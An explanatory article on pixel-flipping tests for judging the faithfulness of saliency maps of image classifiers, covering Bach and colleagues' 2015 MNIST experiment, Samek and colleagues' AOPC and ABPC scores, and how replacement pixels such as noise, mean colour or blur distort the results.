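# Pixel-flipping tests of saliency maps, and how replacement pixels distort them

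## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for every pixel (or region) of an image, meant to measure how much each one mattered to the output of an image classifier. Researchers also call it an attribution map, or a heatmap because they usually display it as a coloured overlay on the image. Dozens of methods exist for making these maps, and they often produce conflicting maps for the same prediction. Pixel-flipping is a test for telling better maps from worse ones. It alters the pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the classifier's score falls. The test has a weakness on photographs, because a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, and the replacement also affects the score.

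### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each possible class. One example in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) is a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, a large breed with a mostly black coat. The photograph comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard challenge version has 1,000 classes. The classifier is VGG-16, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image in layer after layer. It receives the photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 pixels) and classifies it correctly.

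Researchers call the raw numbers from the last layer logits. A logit can be positive or negative and means little on its own: adding 5 to all thousand of them would leave the decision as it was. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, then

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

so that every $P_c$ lies between 0 and 1 and all of them add up to 1.

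Whether a researcher tracks the logit or the probability can matter a good deal, since a probability depends on every logit. In an invented example with three classes, the dog photograph gets a logit of 8 for the right breed, 6 for a similar breed and 2 for "snowmobile", and softmax gives the right breed a probability of 0.88. If altering some pixels lowers only the similar breed's logit, to 4, the right breed's probability rises to 0.98 even though its own logit hasn't changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they synthesised images that a network would score highly for a chosen class. They also tried probabilities, but the resulting images were less striking.

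### Eight ways to make a map

The same paper contains one of the earliest saliency maps for deep classifiers. In a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. The **gradient** map is the absolute value of these derivatives (for a colour image, the largest value across the three channels at each pixel).

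A gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly, which can differ from how much each pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

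**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel, which would give the pixel's exact contribution if the network were linear. It doesn't cure the flat stretch. **Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does. It starts from a reference image $x'$, ordinarily all black, fades it into the real image $x$ in small steps, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

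$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, starting from 0, this gives a score of 1, the full difference. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle in a raw gradient map. **Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the neurons below it. **Grad-CAM** uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the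 result to the size of the image.

The remaining two methods don't use gradients. **Occlusion** slides a patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. Samek and colleagues used patches of 32 × 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time. **RISE** hides many random parts of the image at once, repeats this with new random masks, and gives each pixel roughly the average score of the runs in which it stayed visible.

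Several of these methods compare the image with a version that has something missing. The content used to represent what is missing is called the baseline. It is a whole image in integrated gradients, and the replacement pixels in a test that removes pixels.

| Method | Baseline of its own |
|---|---|
| Gradient | None |
| Gradient times input | None to choose, but zero is the implicit reference |
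| Integrated gradients | A reference image, usually black |
| SmoothGrad | None (the user sets the strength of the noise) |
| LRP | Usually none to choose; zero can be implicit |
| Grad-CAM | None |
| Occlusion | The content of the patch, for instance grey |
| RISE | Whatever fills the hidden parts, such as a constant or a blur |

Sarpong and Commey (2026) count LRP among the methods that depend on a baseline in their taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, even though its user normally supplies no reference image. One reason is that a common LRP rule is known to give the same map as gradient times input on a network built from rectified linear units (neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative) and without bias terms.

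Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value equals the baseline, however much that pixel affects the network's output, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, the dog's black coat therefore scores close to zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this effect on an ImageNet network and notes that any constant baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour.

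So it isn't surprising that the maps differ. On the ImageNet examples of Samek and colleagues, occlusion produces coarse blobs, integrated gradients produces a fine grain of positive and negative pixels, and LRP highlights whole features of the object. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who wants to use one of these maps needs a reason to prefer it to the others.

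### Faithfulness and plausibility

Looking right is a bad reason to trust a saliency map. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output. People tend to confuse the two. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to saliency maps. A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier used, whether or not it looks sensible.

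If a classifier has learned to recognise a dog by the alpine meadow behind it, a faithful saliency map would highlight the grass, even though this would look like a mistake. A map that traced the dog's outline would look right but mislead viewers about how the classifier works. In a milder example from Sundararajan and colleagues' paper, integrated gradients highlights some pixels on the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and they suggest that an object's setting may well contribute to the prediction. A map can also look sharp while showing very little about what the network learned. In a well-known case that Sarpong and Commey report from earlier work, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, produces much the same picture after someone replaces the network's weights with random values.

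Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided labels, because a map should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and labels reflect what people think the model *should* have done. They argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, too. An explanation only approximates the model, so it is always possible to find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful a map is, and for which models and inputs. This graded view is still in use, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

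None of this specifies how to measure faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey find that researchers have defined it operationally in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is the response to perturbation, measured by removing the top-ranked features and seeing how far the prediction drops. A second is completeness, which is now used as a measure and requires the scores to add up to the difference between the predictions for the image and the baseline. They credit a third, "causal faithfulness", to Jacovi and Goldberg, whose paper doesn't use the term or give a formula in its main text.

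A map can be faithful in one of the first two senses but not the other. A map that assigns the whole difference in score to one corner pixel of the dog photograph, and zero to every other pixel, has exactly the right total, but removing that pixel will probably do nothing. Multiplying every pixel's score in a good map by ten makes the total ten times too large but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a test that removes pixels in ranked order gives the same result. A pixel-flipping curve measures faithfulness in the perturbation sense, and a good result doesn't guarantee that the map is faithful in the other senses.

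### Why there is no answer key

For most machine learning tasks, one can compare the output with the correct answer, but for a saliency map there normally isn't one. Samek and colleagues point out that to draw the correct map, an expert would have to understand how the network decides, which nobody knows. Boxes that people have drawn around the dog are available, but they record where the dog is, so comparing a map with them measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

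Even complete knowledge of the function may not single out one map. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes half of the output to each input with the baseline (0, 0), but all of it to $x_2$ with the baseline (1, 0). Both attributions are correct for their baselines, which set what the output is compared with. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by building classifiers in which they know beforehand which features can matter, but someone with an ordinary trained network doesn't have that knowledge.

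We can still treat the map as a claim and test what follows from it. If these pixels mattered most, removing them should lower the model's score most. Pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and a faster fall in the score is taken to mean a more faithful map. All tests of this type assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out without endorsing the assumption. The product $x_1 x_2$ violates it. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, and setting the other to zero then changes nothing, so whichever goes first appears to account for the whole prediction.

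### No input means "missing"

The independence assumption is a problem for both text and images, but removing pixels is also harder than removing words. Someone testing a text classifier can delete a word and use the shorter sentence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of numbers. A removed pixel must therefore be replaced with a number, and any number also represents a colour. Zero is black if the network takes raw pixel values. For the network of Simonyan and colleagues, which was trained on images with the training-set average subtracted, zero represents that average.

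Common replacements for the pixels in a removed region are black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region. Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for treating any of these as a good approximation of the region's absence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. For example, a black patch within a black coat barely changes the photograph.

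Some networks avoid this problem, but standard convolutional classifiers don't. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and processes them as a set of tokens, each tagged with its position, so a researcher can drop the tokens for a region and run the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues recommend this, as does *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), though it only works for whole tiles, not single pixels. Other researchers train networks on incomplete images from the start. The experiments in *MisConv* (2021), for example, include a network that receives both the image and a mask marking which pixels are missing.

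Replacement pixels matter because a classifier learns from a particular set of images. A new image that resembles them is in-distribution, and the network's accuracy on held-out photographs is some evidence that its output for that image is reliable. Training provides no such support when an image is unlike anything in the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The network still produces an output, and because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, it divides all of the probability among the classes it knows. A photograph with a few hundred blacked-out squares may well be OOD. So is the all-black reference image of integrated gradients, which *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) calls a statistical outlier for most pretrained models.

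Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, which is still fully visible. The classifier is a vision transformer, so that architecture alone doesn't prevent the problem if one paints over the image tiles instead of dropping them. Some scans in their dataset already contain black patches, which suggests that the problem has less to do with the colour than with where it appears.

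If a map had ranked those irrelevant regions at the top, altering them would have lowered the score steeply, and the test would have rated the map highly for faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues had already worried in 2017 that the score might drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish an artefact of the alteration from a misbehaving network or a bad saliency map, so they turned to axioms instead.

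## What did Bach and colleagues do in 2015?

Pixel-flipping first appeared as a short experiment in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), a long paper that mainly introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach and colleagues wanted evidence that LRP's maps reflect what the classifier uses as well as looking good. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, which a classifier has to sort into ten classes. They calculated a map for each digit, turned black pixels white and white pixels black in an order based on the map, and recorded how the prediction changed.

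### The network, the map and the flip

The network has three hidden layers of 1,296 rectified linear units each. Bach and colleagues trained it for a million iterations, until it reached 99.2% accuracy. During training they shifted the digits by up to four pixels so that the network would have to rely on shape instead of position. They also added 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white.

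They rescaled the pixels to run from −1 (white) to 1 (black), which matters a good deal for the map. In the version of LRP that they used here, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes the following share to neuron $i$ in the layer below:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. In the bottom layer, $x_i$ is the value of a pixel. With white at −1, blank pixels can get large scores too. If white were 0, they would all score zero, and the map could never show that an empty area mattered.

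Flipping a pixel means multiplying its value by −1, so black becomes white, white becomes black, and the few grey pixels become lighter or darker.

One can calculate an LRP map for any of the ten classes, regardless of which one the network predicts. Positive scores are evidence for the chosen class and negative scores are evidence against it. For example, if the image shows a 4 and the chosen class is "9", the map has negative scores in the gap at the top of the 4, where a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop.

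### What happened to the predictions

Bach and colleagues mostly used the threes and fours in the test set, roughly a thousand of each, and averaged the predictions over all the images of a digit. The prediction for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest positive scores first, but declined only very slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. They concluded that the map distinguishes pixels that are important for identifying a digit from those that play little role.

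The same pattern appears in the average over all ten digits. Flipping the top-ranked pixels first makes the true class's score fall quickly, and another class eventually scores higher.

This comparison is between two parts of the same map. Random ordering is a more demanding control because it tests whether the map does better than no map. Bach and colleagues flipped random pixels too, but they only plotted the results, as dashed lines beside the curves for the near-zero pixels, and didn't discuss them in the text. They also didn't test any other saliency method, although they present pixel-flipping in their discussion as a way to distinguish between two methods whose maps look equally good to a human.

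They also tested the negative scores. They took a 3, calculated its map for the wrong class "8", and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against an 8. The prediction for "3" fell sharply, and after an intermediate number of flips the network identified the digit as an 8. This worked less well for turning fours into nines. The prediction for "4" again fell sharply, but the prediction for "9" rose only moderately, and the altered image looked like a noisy blob on top of a stick.

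The paper includes examples of individual digits in which Bach and colleagues flipped 1% of the pixels at each step until the predicted class changed. When they removed evidence for the original class without targeting another, digits of the same class could end up in different classes, depending on the handwriting. When they targeted a particular wrong class, the results looked plausible to a human. In one example, a 7 being turned into a 1 had a patch of negative scores just above its vertical bar, apparently because the bar was too short for a 1.

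For these individual digits, Bach and colleagues report both the logits and the softmax probabilities.

### Why they didn't use the outline of the digit

Bach and colleagues decided against grading the maps by comparing them with a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. This would have been simpler, but it would have given the best grades to maps with high scores on the digit and zero or negative scores everywhere else, and blank pixels can also be evidence. For example, a 3 is open on the left, and closing it would make an 8. A classifier that distinguishes the two has to use the empty space, so a faithful map has to highlight it.

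In a separate test, Bach and colleagues flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the digit, and the prediction for the correct class still decreased fast. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. If the scores had been compared with a segmentation mask, the high scores outside the digit would have counted as mistakes, even though changing those pixels had a large effect on the network's output.

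Much the same group published a follow-up, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). They argue that a map highlighting the whole of a 3 would match the segmentation mask perfectly but wouldn't explain why the classifier chose "3" over "8" or "9", because the highlighted pixels alone don't distinguish these digits.

The background of a photograph can also be evidence. In one of Bach and colleagues' maps, for a photograph of a tabby cat, part of the evidence lies on the road surface under the cat. The road has a similar colour and texture to the cat's fur.

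### The test suits the map

There is a mathematical reason to expect LRP to do well in this particular test. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this type of LRP always equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient. The modification is to replace the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of the neuron's output to its input. For a rectified linear unit, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it isn't, so the modified gradient is the ordinary gradient. This is why LRP gives the same map as gradient times input on a network like the one in the flipping experiment:

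$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had already shown this in *Not Just A Black Box*. Their proof allows biases as long as the denominator $z_j$ includes them, as it does here.

Now consider what a flip does. It changes the pixel from $x_i$ to $-x_i$, a difference of $-2x_i$. If the network were linear, the logit would change by

$$-2x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = -2R_i$$

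Flipping a pixel with a score of 0.3 would lower the logit by 0.6, and flipping one with a score of zero would leave it unchanged. So, to a first approximation, ranking pixels by their scores also ranks them by how much flipping each one would lower the logit.

A plain gradient map doesn't have this advantage. Where a pixel is fully black or fully white, $|x_i| = 1$, so the gradient map and the LRP map have scores of the same size and differ only in sign. The gradient map takes absolute values, so it ranks a pixel whose flip would raise the logit the same as one whose flip would lower it equally. It would probably produce a flatter curve for that reason alone.

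The result isn't circular, though. The approximation is only reliable for small changes, and a flip is the largest change a pixel can undergo. The experiment also flips many pixels using one map, calculated on the original image. The network could have behaved very differently from its linear approximation after the first few flips, so the sharp fall is evidence that the ranking remained informative.

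In their follow-up, Samek and colleagues argue that such tests don't artificially favor LRP, because the tests don't depend on LRP's principle of conserving relevance from layer to layer. They are right that the tests don't depend on this principle, but that doesn't address the point about flips.

### Why the replacement is a smaller problem with digits

In the MNIST experiment, there is relatively little danger that the replacement pixels will make an image out-of-distribution.

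The main reason is that the pixels are nearly binary. According to *Variational Inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016), the images underlying MNIST were purely black and white, and the greys came from smoothing the edges when the digits were normalised. Flipping a pixel therefore almost always produces a value that appeared many times in the network's training data. Researchers also don't have to choose a baseline, since the opposite of black is white.

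A grey patch would be more out of place than flipped pixels, because mid-grey hardly occurs in MNIST except along the edges of strokes. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) argues that classifiers trained on essentially binary digits are more easily confused by non-binary values. It suggests that this may account for almost all of the effectiveness of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. That is a strong claim, but even a weaker version would favour flips over grey patches.

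The training noise probably helps as well. Salt-and-pepper noise puts isolated black specks on the white background and white specks in the strokes, and a few flipped pixels look much the same. The network was trained to classify digits despite such specks, so a few flipped pixels shouldn't confuse it much. This is an inference from how Bach and colleagues trained the network. They didn't add the noise for the flipping test, and they didn't compare the result with that of a network trained without noise.

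The inference gets weaker as the number of flips grows. If the noise sets 10% of pixels to black or white with equal probability, about half of them already have the value they receive, so only about 5% of the image flips. Flipping much more than that takes the image outside the range the network was trained on. Flipping every pixel produces a white digit on a black background, which is unlike anything in the training set even though each pixel value is ordinary.

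It is also weaker because the map determines which pixels are flipped. Noise puts specks in random places, while the pixels selected by a map tend to lie together and affect the output in the same direction, so training on random specks gives the network no particular protection against flipping them. This training may even exaggerate the difference between the map's curve and the random one, because the network has learned to tolerate random flips specifically.

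How much this matters depends on what the flips produce. When a 3 turns into a recognisable 8, the image still resembles the training data, and the classifier can reasonably change its prediction. The noisy blob that came from the fours is harder to interpret. The score for "4" could have fallen sharply because the flips removed the evidence for a 4, or because the training data contained no such shape.

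Even a successful flip adds information as well as removing it. Blackening the open side of a 3 removes the evidence that it is a 3 and adds a stroke that belongs to an 8. The curve shows the combined effect. With digits, one can see what the added pixels mean, which is rarely possible with a patch of noise on a photograph.

### The limits that the authors stated

Bach and colleagues called the experiment a "semi-quantitative" analysis and presented the results as curves and example images rather than as a single score. In their discussion, they described pixel-flipping as a starting point and left the search for a universal measure of heatmap quality to future work.

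They also admit that digits favour their method mildly. Recognising digits depends on geometry, which a network can learn well, and they expect a well-trained network to give more informative maps than a poor one. What a network learns about digits may also be closer to human knowledge than what it learns about complex natural scenes. To show that LRP works beyond digits, they refer to their maps of photographs, made with a network trained on ImageNet. But they didn't run a flipping test on those photographs. They judged the maps by whether they seemed plausible to a human, which isn't evidence of faithfulness by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction.

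Bach and colleagues' most important caveat for later work concerns how to replace pixels in photographs, which have no equivalent of a flip. They expected that each category of object might need a different mask. A grey box may hide a flower well, they write, but it won't effectively hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Bach and colleagues worried that the box might remove too little. When they discuss flipping, they don't mention the opposite danger, that the box might itself change the prediction by making the image look strange. They raise a similar problem elsewhere in the paper, where they consider explaining an image by comparing it with a point on the straight line between it and an image of another class. They warn that for natural images, such a line is likely to depart strongly from the region where real images lie, and the resulting maps would be poor. A photograph with grey boxes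 on it may also fall outside that region, as may the photographs in the follow-up by Samek and colleagues, which replaced small regions with random values.

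## How is the curve computed on photographs and turned into a score?

In their 2015 follow-up to the digit experiment, Samek and colleagues extended pixel-flipping to photographs by replacing the flip with a general operation that overwrites a small region of the image. They also defined scores that summarise the curves as a single number. Later versions mostly keep this procedure but change the replacement pixels, the stopping point or the score formula.

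### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the image $x$ and record the score $f(x)$ of the class it predicts.
2. Calculate a saliency map for that class, divide the image into small regions and rank them from most to least relevant.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked region with the baseline, run the classifier on the altered image and record the new score.
4. Overwrite the next region as well, run the classifier again, and continue until $L$ regions have gone.
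5. Repeat this for many images and average the scores at each step.

If $r_1, \dots, r_L$ are the ranked regions and $g$ is the operation that overwrites one of them, the altered images are

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The ranking comes from the intact photograph and stays fixed. The test follows the class the classifier predicts, so it doesn't need correct labels.

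The operation $g$ can be almost anything, such as noise, a constant colour or a blur. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes this choice in the definition of the score by drawing each altered image from a distribution $q$, which depends on the original image and the regions removed so far. Two tests with different $q$ therefore measure different quantities, even with the same map, classifier and photographs.

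### From curves to scores

Samek and colleagues summarise a MoRF curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the score:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The $k = 0$ term is always zero because the image is still intact.

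Suppose we divide a photograph into four regions and the classifier gives the intact image a score of 0.90. In this invented example, the scores are:

| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF score | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Drop from 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| LeRF score | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| LeRF minus MoRF | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |

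The drops add up to 2.50, and dividing by five gives an AOPC of 0.50. Some papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), instead report the area under the curve, for which smaller is better. The two are closely related, since the average MoRF score here, 0.40, is the starting score of 0.90 minus the AOPC.

An AOPC of 0.50 means little by itself, because if the classifier is fragile or the replacement is harsh, any order of removal will produce a large drop. If removing the same four regions in random order had given 0.45, the map's ordering would account for only 0.05 of the score.

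Another control is to reverse the ranking. In the "least relevant first" order, or LeRF, the test starts with the regions at the bottom of the ranking. With a good map, the score should stay close to its original value for a long time and collapse only near the end. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

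In the example, the gaps add up to 1.23, so the ABPC is 0.246.

Both curves start at 0.90 because they start from the same photograph. They both end at 0.10 because the test has replaced all four regions by then, regardless of order. The final score is the classifier's response to an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it contains no information about the map. If the replacement pixels are random noise, the two final images are different draws, and the curves meet only on average. If the test stops before it has covered the whole image, the two orders have replaced different regions and the curves needn't meet.

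ABPC also equals the AOPC of the MoRF curve minus the AOPC of the LeRF curve (0.50 − 0.254 in the example), so anything that lowers both curves by the same amount at each step cancels out. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) calls this gap Symmetric Relevance Gain and uses it partly because it removes some of the effects of out-of-distribution images.

Small differences in the formula change the result. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leaves out the intact image and divides by the number of replacements. With the same curves, the ABPC in the example would then be 1.23/4, or about 0.31.

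A single number also doesn't show the shape of the curve. When Samek and colleagues applied pixel-flipping to three methods in their 2020 review, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first, but its curve then flattened. Such a method looks better the earlier the test stops. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the area over only the first 5% and the first 20% of the curve, which emphasizes the highest-ranked pixels.

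### The comparison on three datasets

The 2015 study compared three kinds of saliency map: LRP, the gradient map (which Samek and colleagues call a sensitivity map), and deconvolution. Deconvolution passes a signal backward through the network's filters and discards negative values along the way. The study used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, ImageNet and the scene collections MIT Places and SUN397. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes.

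They divided each image into non-overlapping regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked regions one at a time. Each region covers 0.157% of the image, so the replacements altered 15.7% of it. They drew the colour of each replacement pixel at random from a uniform distribution, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. This took about five million runs of the classifier for each ordering on each dataset.

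LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution, which clearly beat random ordering too. The advantage over random ordering also depended on the photographs, and was much larger on ImageNet than on the scenes. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less in a photograph of an object.

The gradient maps did worse than random ordering on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, at least over the first replacements, even though the network was the same. Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to the network having been trained on MIT Places. They argue that its derivatives are less meaningful for SUN397 images, which lie outside its training data, because training didn't shape the function properly there.

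This explanation is plausible, but it raises a problem for the test. If ordinary photographs from another collection are far enough from the training data to make derivatives unreliable, photographs with up to 100 squares of coloured noise are probably even further away, and the whole comparison depends on the classifier's scores for those images.

Samek and colleagues' 2017 journal version repeats the comparison with regions from 1 × 1 to 19 × 19 pixels. A version of LRP came first at every size, but deconvolution beat the gradient maps only at the two largest sizes, 9 × 9 and 19 × 19. They suggest that deconvolution maps resemble the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Replacing a region of about that size destroys what a filter responds to, while replacing a single pixel barely affects it. LRP's win is fairly robust to region size, although all of these tests used uniform noise.

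AOPC also depends on how good the classifier is. In a smaller experiment, Samek and colleagues calculated it at several points while training a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and found that it correlated with the network's performance. They see this as a possible way to assess networks without labels. The correlation also means that a network with a higher AOPC than another doesn't necessarily have more faithful maps.

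### Four replacements

Samek and colleagues recognized the out-of-distribution problem from the start. Their preprint has an appendix on choosing the replacement, which the journal version omits. It says that an ideal method would remove information without introducing spurious structure. The method also wouldn't disrupt the image's statistics much or move the image far from the "data manifold", the part of the space of possible images where real ones lie.

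They compared four baselines on SUN397, using LRP maps and the output of the network's last linear layer:

| Baseline | What replaces each pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | A random colour, with all colours equally likely | Both curves fall steeply; large ABPC |
| Dirichlet noise | A random colour from a distribution fitted to natural images | Both curves fall steeply; large ABPC |
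| Mean colour | The average colour at that position across all images | No abrupt fall; smaller ABPC |
| Blur | A blurred version of the region (Gaussian filter, σ = 3) | MoRF curve relatively flat; smaller ABPC |

The Dirichlet noise was meant to match the statistics of the photographs. Uniform noise has an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some pixel positions in the photographs averaged over 0.55, since the top of an image often shows bright sky. The mean colour in this appendix also varies with position, so a patch of it can contain more than one colour. *Playing the network backward* and *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* instead use "mean colour" for the average of the individual image.

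Samek and colleagues concluded that blurring does not remove information, that the network can also handle constant values, and that the two kinds of noise remove information effectively. They used uniform noise in the main study.

The flat curve for blur is a drawback, because a test in which the score barely moves can't distinguish good maps from bad ones. This makes a recent result harder to interpret. The preprint *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) presents a method for explaining VMamba, a classifier that scans an image as several sequences. The method significantly outperformed MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such networks, when pixels were replaced with the mean colour. With blur, the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger network, and on the smaller one the new method was only shown to be no worse. The advantage might have been an artefact of the mean colour, or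 blur might have left too much of the image intact to reveal it.

However, noise conflicts with the stated ideal because it adds squares of coloured speckle, which are spurious structure and rare in photographs. The Dirichlet noise matches the overall distribution of colours, but it doesn't make neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

Samek and colleagues give a different reason for uniform noise in the main text. They consider a region highly relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score, and they didn't want to restrict the test to specialised ways of removing information. In the journal version, they add that a model-based replacement could introduce biases from the model's assumptions, whereas uniform noise treats all regions equally and explores "the whole imaging space". They also describe testing the classifier "off the data manifold" as an advantage, although in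 the preprint's appendix they had treated distance from the manifold as something to avoid.

Uniform noise varies less in practice than this argument suggests. A single channel value has a standard deviation of 0.289, so the average of 81 independent values has a standard deviation of 0.289/9, or 0.032. Each channel of a 9 × 9 patch will therefore usually average between 0.44 and 0.56. In practice every draw is greyish speckle, although a patch of fur or smooth sky is possible in principle. Ten repetitions average over different speckles and cover very little of the range of possible replacements.

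### Removed information or damage?

Choosing the replacement with the largest ABPC seems reasonable, because it rewards a replacement that hurts the classifier when applied to relevant regions and leaves it alone otherwise. But it can't tell removed information from damage. As a simplification, suppose that every drop in the score is the sum of a part due to lost information, $I$, and a part due to the replacement artefact, $A$. If bars stand for averages along each curve, then

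$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \big(\bar{I}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} - \bar{I}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big) + \big(\bar{A}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} - \bar{A}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big)$$

The second bracket is zero if a patch does the same damage wherever it is placed, but there is little reason to expect that. Speckle may disrupt features that the network relies on when it covers a dog's face, but do nothing on a plain wall. An ABPC of 0.25 could therefore consist entirely of lost information, or of 0.10 from lost information and 0.15 from damage.

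Comparing noise with mean colour shows the problem most clearly. Neither replacement depends on what was in the region, so both erase its contents completely. If we replace the same regions in the same order, the same original pixels remain in both cases, and only the replacement pixels differ. The steeper fall with noise must therefore come from how the network responds to the replacement, not from removing more of the photograph. Blur is different because it keeps some of the original content.

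The mean-colour curve can still be wrong, because a smooth patch can resemble sky and keep the score too high for a class that has sky in it. The ABPC remains useful because, unlike AOPC, it cancels damage that is independent of position.

The choice of replacement is also circular. Samek and colleagues describe ABPC as an indicator of the quality of the map, the classifier's scoring function and the replacement. Using it to judge replacements therefore requires assuming that the map is good. They assumed this for LRP, and then used uniform noise to compare LRP with other methods. LRP could still have lost that comparison, so the result isn't worthless, but the replacement wasn't neutral because LRP's ranking had helped to select it.

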